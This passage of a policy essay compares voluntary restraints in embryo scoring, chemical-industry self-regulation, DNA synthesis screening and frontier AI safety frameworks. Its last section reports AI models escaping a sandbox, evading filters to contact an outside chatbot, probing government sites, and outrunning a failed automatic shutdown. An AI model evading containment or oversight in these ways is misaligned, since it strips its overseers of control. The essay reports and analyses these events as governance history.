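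How much parents gain depends on how much of the difference between people the score explains and how many embryos they have. Call the explained share *s*. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and embryos from the same parents vary only half as much in their scores, measured as variance, as unrelated people do. The scores of siblings therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*s*/2). The best of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. This gives the following expected gains in IQ points over a randomly chosen embryo:

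| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |

In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points, or 2.5 centimetres for height. They also checked height scores in 28 large families with adult children. The highest-scoring child was the tallest in only seven of those families.

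Scores have improved since then. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company Herasight claims a gain of six to nine IQ points. With ten embryos, even a six-point gain would require a score that explained about 14 percent of the variation. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus, a competitor, projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest, the best embryo is only about 7 points above the average of the ten, which is the relevant comparison for parents who would otherwise have chosen at random.

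The real gain is smaller for several reasons. Scores for intelligence partly reflect the homes people grew up in, which siblings share. Saskia Selzam and colleagues found in 2019 that such scores predicted differences between families about 60 percent better than differences within them. Many embryo transfers also fail, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. Most of the underlying data comes from people of European descent, and the geneticist Alicia Martin told Scientific American that the scores don't work well for less-studied populations.

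For diseases, the same arithmetic can make the benefit look large or small. Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of people and a score explains 7 percent of the variation in susceptibility, as is roughly true of schizophrenia. Under a standard model, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos cuts the child's risk to about 0.5 percent. A company can advertise this as halving the risk, but about 200 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case. Scoring their 1,000 embryos would cost about $2.5 million at $2,500 each, the price that The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* gives for the company Orchid.

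This understates the benefit for parents who screen for many diseases at once, or who have one in the family. NPR interviewed a man with type 1 diabetes who mainly wanted to spare his child the illness (*These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, 2026). His child's starting risk was higher than average, so the same proportional reduction would be worth more to him.

### The societies object and the companies sell

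The European Society of Human Genetics called embryo scoring "an unproven, unethical practice" in the title of its 2021 statement. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine say the science cannot yet produce reliable estimates. Susan Klugman, a former president of the college, told NPR that parents choosing one trait might unknowingly choose a disease along with it. Disability rights advocates object to the purpose of embryo scoring as well as its accuracy. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Designer Babies* (2024) explains that many of them blame the disadvantages of disability more on discrimination than on the conditions themselves.

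Scientists are divided over the societies' position, as Porneso (2026) describes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. The companies say that they have validated their estimates and that critics once condemned IVF too. Some also criticize one another. Herasight presents scores for 17 diseases in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* and warns that customers cannot interpret scores from companies that don't validate them properly. It has also accused Nucleus of making misleading predictions. This criticism may expose bad science, but Herasight has no reason to question whether anyone should sell embryo scores at all.

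| Company | What it scores | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Orchid | Disease risks only | $2,500 an embryo |
| Herasight | Disease risks, height, body mass index, longevity and IQ | $50,000, or about $20,000 without IQ |
| Nucleus Genomics | Disease risks, height, IQ, eye colour, baldness, left-handedness and others | $5,999 when it launched in 2025 |

The lower Herasight price comes from *The Practical Guide to Superbabies*, where one contributor complained that the company should not withhold IQ scores from customers who paid "only" $20,000. IVF costs thousands of dollars more. The companies told NPR that by May 2026 they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents.

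One company's attempt at restraint did not limit what parents could buy. Genomic Prediction, which pioneered the service, offered only health scores. But through its partnership with Nucleus, its customers could forward their embryos' data to Nucleus, which would predict IQ and height.

Fertility doctors could have blocked embryo scoring, because no company can score an embryo until a clinic has removed some of its cells. When doctors' societies advised against cystic fibrosis screening in the 1990s, doctors mostly held off. But enough clinics now cooperate with the scoring companies to keep them in business. Patients pay for each attempt, and clinics that already remove cells for chromosome tests have little extra work to do.

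Demand may also be broader than the objections suggest. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61 percent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

American law does little to restrain the companies. The FDA doesn't review their scores, and the 2025 ruling would make it hard to start. Britain lets clinics test embryos only for serious conditions that its fertility regulator has approved, and clinics may not choose embryos by polygenic score. But patients there have a legal right to their data, and in December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that couples were requesting their embryos' raw data from British clinics and sending it to Herasight in the United States.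 The stem cell scientist Dusko Ilic (2026, in *Embryo testing*) argues that technology now reveals more about embryos than is clinically useful and asks where to draw the line.

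## What separates the restraints that lasted from those that failed?

Professional societies objected to embryo scoring, and scientists objected to starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but in the United States only the limit on edited embryos has held.

The table below compares 17 restraints from recombinant DNA, the internet and genetic testing. Nine of them lasted, meaning that people kept the limit, revised it on new evidence or made it binding. The other eight eroded, or somebody bypassed them. The scores describe the time when somebody stood to gain by breaking the limit:

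- **Threat:** Could a law, a lawsuit or the loss of a grant credibly punish a breach?
- **Chokepoint:** Was there a gatekeeper, and did it refuse rule-breakers ("used") or let them through ("unused")?
- **Cheap:** Did compliance take little time and money, leaving aside lost sales?
- **Few:** Did about a dozen organizations or fewer decide whether the limit held?
- **Harm:** Would the danger have fallen on the rule-breaker as well as on others?
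- **Evidence:** Did new findings justify a change before anyone loosened or broke the limit?
- **Revenue:** Did somebody's income depend on breaking the limit?

| Restraint | Outcome | Threat | Chokepoint | Cheap | Few | Harm | Evidence | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Kept | No | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Containment rules for K-12 | Revised | Yes | Used | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
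| NIH Guidelines at companies | Kept | Yes | Used | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No outdoor release without review | Made binding | Yes | Used | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No pregnancies from edited embryos (US) | Made binding | Yes | Used | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| .org as a public trust | Made binding | Yes | Used | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Slowing down on a crowded network | Kept, with revisions | No | Used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
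| Huntington's testing protocol | Kept, with revisions | No | Used | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delay of cystic fibrosis screening | Revised | Yes | Used | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plasmid rule at UCSF | Eroded | Yes | Unused | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Reporting harm in gene therapy trials | Eroded | Yes | Unused | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| No advertising on Usenet | Eroded | No | None | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
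| Refusing third-party cookies | Eroded | No | Unused | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Obeying robots.txt | Bypassed by some | No | None | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| BRCA tests only in research | Eroded | No | Unused | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A professional involved in consumer tests | Bypassed | No | None | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No embryo scoring | Bypassed | No | Unused | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

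### Which conditions matter

| Condition | Present in the 9 that lasted | Present in the 8 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Credible threat of law or liability | 6 | 2 |
| Chokepoint exists | 8 | 5 |
| Chokepoint used | 8 | 0 |
| Cheap to keep | 6 | 5 |
| Few actors | 5 | 5 |
| Harm falls on the rule-breaker | 4 | 1 |
| New evidence came first | 5 | 0 |
| Revenue depends on a breach | 4 | 6, and partly in 2 more |

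Having few companies involved made no visible difference to whether a restraint lasted. Two companies made nearly all web browsers and two sold BRCA tests, and the limits in both fields eroded. How easy a restraint was to follow also made little difference. Netscape could have refused third-party cookies by changing one default setting, but did not.

Two of the conditions explain less than they seem to. None of the failures followed new evidence, but that is partly because a limit loosened on new evidence counts as revised, not failed. The chokepoint scores are nearly circular too, because a gatekeeper who turns rule-breakers away has already made the limit hold. A more useful question is why some gatekeepers refuse. The laboratories that tested for Huntington's disease had little to sell, and ICANN had a contract and was under an attorney general's scrutiny. Myriad, by contrast, earned its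 money from testing.

The most informative condition is whether anyone's income depended on breaking the limit. In five cases nobody's did, and all five limits lasted. In ten cases somebody's clearly did, and only four of those limits lasted. A credible threat of law or liability backed all four of them, but none of the six that failed.

Three of those four limits became law or contract, so the threat helped make them binding. Cystic fibrosis screening is the only case where a limit stayed voluntary for years against a clear commercial interest, and the threat there was lawsuits against doctors.

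In the two remaining failures, at UCSF and in the gene therapy trials, researchers could have lost their grants but broke the rules anyway. They did so out of sight, so they had little reason to expect punishment. The threat of punishment therefore seems to deter researchers only when someone can see them break the rules.

Restraints may be more likely to last when breaking them endangers the rule-breaker, but these cases are not enough to establish that, because all four lasting limits that carried this danger also faced no pressure from revenue.

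### A code for the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a test of this pattern, because pollution harms neighbours more than shareholders and cutting it costs money. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Favourable opinion of the industry was falling at the time, from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and companies assessed their own progress.

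King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They studied about 1,500 chemical firms with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the level predicted for its size and branch of the industry. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by their size.

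Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were in 1996. Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and to pollute more than their size and sector would predict. Their relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members. The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at about their old pace.

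The evidence that the code made members worse is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The data better support the conclusion that membership did not speed up improvement.

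Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies chose whether to join. The code would look less effective than it was if firms with the hardest clean-up problems joined to get help, and more effective if the firms that joined already planned to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using local pressure on a company's other plants to help predict whether it joined. Pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead Dow to join but would not directly make its Louisiana plant cleaner.

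Their working paper covered 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did not reduce pollution relative to comparable plants of non-members. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was cutting that figure by 6 percent a year, so joining would have cancelled more than a year of reductions.

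### Who joins, and who enforces

A trade association's code can be useful to its members without reducing pollution. Lenox argues that some firms join because following their industry's standard practices makes it easier to deny negligence in court. Large firms with well-known names join because they lose most when the public turns against the industry. If enough of them join, they may keep a code going even if smaller firms contribute nothing. Barnett and King found signs that a self-regulatory body lessened the spillovers from its participants to the wider industry.

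Firms may also restrain themselves to prevent regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) shows in a theoretical model that when consumers find it costly to organize politically, firms can do just enough voluntarily to make a campaign for regulation not worth the trouble. This complicates the finding about threats of law, because the chemical industry faced the threat as a whole, while a single member that did little faced no penalty.

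King and Lenox thought the remedy was punishment by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear power operators' safety institute. The institute covered few companies, in a market with limited competition, and was backed by a federal regulator. It twice shared its assessment of a member with the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

Responsible Care later acquired outside checks, and from 2005 members had to obtain certification from a third party. Tuck School of Business carries King's account of a federal report that credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise". The later evidence is less flattering:

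- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions.
- Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

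One possible reason is that the certifiers did not check whether companies' safety measures worked. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes the optional checks that the association introduced in 1994. The reviewers confirmed, for instance, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but did not evaluate whether the plan worked. If the compulsory checks were similar, a company could pass without becoming any safer.

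The code had more influence on the companies that members did business with. Nash reviews a study of 16 mid-sized members, all of which had begun auditing the firms that carried their chemicals. A handful had dropped distributors that fell short. The distributors' trade association then adopted a stricter code that required on-site audits by an outside company, and it expelled nine firms that refused. Manufacturers could stop dealing with a distributor, much as Cambridge's banks could decline to lend to a biotechnology firm. But Nash adds that nobody had yet measured whether the stricter code reduced harm.

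### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from companies that make it. Some of these companies voluntarily check their customers and compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can undercut one that doesn't.

Voluntary screening has left gaps. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of them to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These goals suggest that the industry now falls short of both figures.

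On November 5, 2026, the White House made screening compulsory for part of the market. Under the new policy, researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the suppliers must report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening tools and test suppliers, who previously vouched for their own compliance. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

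| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals |
| Orders | 50 letters or longer | Shorter ones |
| Benchtop machines | New ones, which must refuse jobs that a verified screening tool has not authorized | Those already in laboratories |
| Countries | United States | Everywhere else |

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes biosecurity specialists who disagreed about how much the new US rules on synthetic DNA achieve. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the job. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that people can alter an organism without ordering synthetic DNA.

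The NIH Guidelines of 1976 had the same basic gap, since they too bound only recipients of federal money. A supplier that sells to universities and private firms may find it simplest to screen every order, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could extend the duty to screen to the whole market. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation of that kind, unlike the biotechnology firms that wanted to avoid a statute in 1977. A law would remove the advantage that competitors gain by not screening.

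Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says this industry support is one source of the policy's political momentum, but warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules it must follow. Foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt screening too, so the policy could spread without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

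Screening fits the pattern in the three fields fairly well. Honest suppliers do not need dangerous orders to make money, and many screened voluntarily. Screening was weakest where a supplier could save money by skipping it and nobody could see or punish that.

### What earlier comparisons found

Scholars who studied a single success in depth tend to credit the scientists. *Self-Regulation of Science* attributes the success of the recombinant DNA rules to researchers' willingness to pause exciting work and talk openly with outsiders. But it calls that openness "thus far never replicated", which would make the case a poor guide to other fields. Enforcement also helped, since the NIH could withhold grants and several towns turned the guidelines into law.

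Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, asked whether recombinant DNA resembled early efforts to prepare for the risks of AI. Grace lists factors that seemed to matter, including the cooperation of funders, legal liability, the prospect of legislation, commercial involvement and the size of the field. Most of these also appear in the table above, but a single case cannot show which of them determined the outcome. Grace also considers whether a precaution is worth having even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The moratorium was not, since it only delayed research, but better laboratory safety was useful anyway, and Paul Berg later considered it one of Asilomar's most important results.

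People also propose vivid dangers and the support of respected experts as conditions for successful self-restraint. Neither condition reliably distinguishes the restraints that lasted from those that failed. Professional societies supported confining BRCA tests to research, and unnecessary surgery was a vivid enough danger, but Myriad sold the test anyway.

Vermeer compared the internet and genetic engineering with nuclear technology and encryption, and emphasized shared norms, partnerships between government and business, and control of physical things. Physical control helps explain why nuclear weapons spread more slowly than American officials had feared, but it explains less about the cases in this report. The rule for slowing down on a crowded network lasted even though it exists only in software, while the restraint on the UCSF plasmid, a physical object in a laboratory, did not.

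Vermeer's account of encryption is the strongest evidence against the idea that law protects a restraint from commerce. In 1979 the US National Security Agency began discussing its worries openly with academics, who came to accept some security review of cryptography research. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption. Over the next two decades banks, online shops and hospitals came to need encryption, and American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. The consensus collapsed, and the government lifted most of the export restrictions within a few years of 1996.

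The legal limit on encryption failed once enough companies needed to break it, but the government had imposed it and scientists had only partly agreed with it. A 1996 National Academies report also concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, so the change was arguably a revision of policy rather than a failure of self-restraint.

Stephen Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* examines private enforcers outside laboratories, including fire insurers. Insurers had to pay for fires, so they had a financial reason to inspect factories, which helps explain why some gatekeepers act.

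### How far to trust the pattern

The clearest pattern in the table is that, where income depended on a breach, all four limits that lasted were backed by a credible threat and none of the six that failed were. If four of the ten cases had been scored "yes" at random, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 210. That figure overstates the evidence, because the cases were scored after their outcomes were known and there were seven conditions to try. Some scores are also debatable. For example, AI companies that sign the European Union's code of practice have a legal reason to obey robots.txt, and counting that as a credible threat would break the match.

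The cases are not independent either, since five of the 17 come from recombinant DNA, where the same people, agencies and fears recur. A fairer test would score restraints from other fields before finding out whether they lasted.

Fame also affects which cases get studied. Historians write about Asilomar because it was dramatic and about UCSF because reporters exposed it. Limits that everybody quietly follows or that people quietly drop leave fewer records. Vermeer chose four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, so his sample reflects that debate as well as history.

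Writers also disagree about what counts as success. Some accounts count the nuclear physicists' secrecy as a success of self-governance, though the 1939 appeal failed and only the journal editors' 1940 system worked. Vermeer defines a failure of governance as a breach of controls that leads to an outcome most people consider bad. By that definition, the UCSF breach was not a failure, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

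The five outcomes used here describe what people did and leave their motives aside, so there is no need to decide whether doctors delayed cystic fibrosis screening out of concern for couples or fear of lawsuits, or whether DNA companies want a law to protect the public or to burden their rivals. But motives help predict what people will do next. A company that follows a rule because doing so is profitable may stop when it no longer is, and until then its record would look the same as that of a company acting on principle.

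## How has self-restraint in AI fared as the money has grown?

Researchers began proposing limits on advanced AI when it earned almost nothing, and some of them now run very valuable companies. Dario Amodei helped lead research at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, when it held back a text generator in 2019. He was running Anthropic when its shares began trading publicly in November 2026.

### Principles, a staged release and a letter

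In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, invited AI researchers and executives to Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI that can improve itself should be under strict controls. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the principles.

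Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the process shut out the public and strengthened industry's control over AI policy. They recall that veterans of the 1975 conference returned to Asilomar in 2000 and agreed that their model no longer suited new technologies. One reason was that commercial interests in genetics had created conflicts of interest, which weakened scientists' claim to govern themselves.

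Blue and Hogan also find many of the principles vague. For example, one calls for a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, and nobody could prove that this had not happened. Blue and Hogan show who shaped the agenda, but not that the principles prevented any law. Most of the principles forbade too little for anyone to break them. The appeal not to cut corners was more definite, but it seems to have eroded, since Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

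OpenAI set a more concrete limit in February 2019. It feared that people would use its model GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it withheld the full version and published a smaller one. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and the smaller one had 124 million. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while it watched for misuse. Two young researchers built and published their own copy of the full model that August. In November OpenAI released the full model itself, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

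By the definitions used here, OpenAI revised the restraint, because it collected evidence first, although the copy had already removed much of the reason for waiting. During those nine months, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to a successor, GPT-3, but never published the model's parameters. Keeping a model private now protected the product as well as the public, so it no longer showed that a company was giving something up.

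In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major developer announced a pause. Musk signed, and four months later announced his own AI company. The biologists' letter of 1974 had worked partly because its authors were promising to hold off on their own experiments, but few of the 2023 signers could have stopped any training. None of the five outcomes applies, because the people who could have kept the limit never adopted it.

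### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add specified protections before releasing it and sometimes before training it further. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies typically include a commitment to halt development if the ability appears before the protections are ready.

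Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted them to be "forcing functions", meaning that if a company would have to stop without certain safeguards, its staff would hurry to build them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

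Self-restraint has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether a new model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it assumed the model had and switched on stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger security for the model's weights (its parameters). Anthropic has kept these protections in place and says they came at a reasonable cost.

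The tests turned out to be the weak point. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that it is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

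### What the companies tightened and loosened

| | Tightened | Loosened | Made conditional on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular public reports on risk; outside review in some cases | Time between tests; protection against insiders; promise to hold back unsafe models | February 2026: will delay for safety if it is clearly in the lead |
| OpenAI | No internet access in frontier training | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
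| Google DeepMind | Added manipulation and resistance to human control; extended safety reviews to internal use | Stopped treating some protections as its duty alone | By February 2025: may follow its rules only if others adopt similar ones |

Some of Anthropic's early changes were small. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

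A change in May 2025 is harder to defend. ASL-3 security was supposed to protect model weights from theft, including by most employees. On May 14, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the company had made an exception only for the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision, but it weakened this part of the standard, and nothing suggests that insiders had become less dangerous that month.

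Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 divided the policy into what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals and what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strongest protections into the second group. The company cited the ambiguous tests, an American political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards without help from governments.

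Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents self-restraint as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Frédéric Joliot reasoned similarly when he published his neutron measurements in 1939.

The argument has some force. It explains why restraint is costly, but it is not evidence that the danger has shrunk. Anthropic repealed the promise without first breaking it, which counts as erosion under the definitions used here. The company said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that being honest about such constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

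Conditional promises work only if companies can see what their rivals do, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. It promises to delay dangerous work when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may seldom apply.

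On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, partly to do so before reaching the higher levels. On November 10 it declared that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from Anthropic's share prospectus, which cites the company's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

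The threshold is crossed when AI doubles the rate at which AI itself improves. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to 81 times as much (9 × 9), because it would contain two years of progress. Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company must get an outside review if it heavily redacts its next risk report, and it has set itself goals for security and monitoring. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of these goals, an automated way of finding gaps in its safeguards, almost three months early. The company chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. Version 3.4 was still in force on December 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

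OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still bars the release of a model with a "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. An internal group recommends those safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders.

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, it said it would handle the matter through its rules for users and for model behaviour. In May 2026 it announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with a California law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers harmful manipulation, a related subject, so outside requirements restored some of what the company had dropped. OpenAI keeps its voluntary policy alongside the framework for cases where it chooses to go beyond the law.

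In 2018, after employees protested against its work for a US military drone programme, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It deleted the promise in February 2025, on the day it published the second version of its safety framework, and cited global competition for leadership in AI. This is one of the clearest cases of eroding self-restraint, because no one had found AI weapons to be safer than people thought in 2018.

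### Keeping promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights and help users recognize AI-generated content. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50 percent, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. On protecting model weights the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

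These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. But outsiders cannot tell that company from one with poor security, so the promise puts little pressure on either.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published frameworks by the end of 2025. In its progress report to the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) cited the framework it had published in December 2023, five months before it made the promise. The Seoul commitment required little that the three leading developers weren't already doing.

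The frameworks also varied in quality. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. Few companies had stated how much risk they would accept or when they would stop developing a model. The criteria are demanding, since aviation had decades to develop its methods. But a company that combined the best practices already in use would have scored 52 percent, so even the leaders could have improved by copying one another.

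### Pauses in 2026

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | How it ended, or would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | After two weeks, though its largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Announced September 25 | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | After new safeguards and tests |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | When a model met its safety standard |
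| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | When it had better security and alignment, with more delay if needed |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | When safety measures caught up |

In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and the company's first pause followed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. Three weeks later, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

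At that time OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service because it was short of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing training, because it can use the idle machines to serve customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage would have made the pause less of a sacrifice than it looked.

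The second pause began after another escape. On September 20 a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

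According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed work after tightening its security controls and barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one. By November it could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

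OpenAI lifted this restraint only after it had fixed specific faults, so "revised" describes the outcome best. It had stated its conditions in advance, as the geneticists did with cystic fibrosis screening. But unlike the geneticists, who relied on pilot studies that anyone could read, OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and decided that it had passed.

During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal system, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

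The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of commercial restraint, because the model was ready to sell. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay the day before a White House meeting of AI executives, when it had every reason to look careful. It kept that model back, but a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in use by mid-November, so the delay cost OpenAI some weeks of sales.

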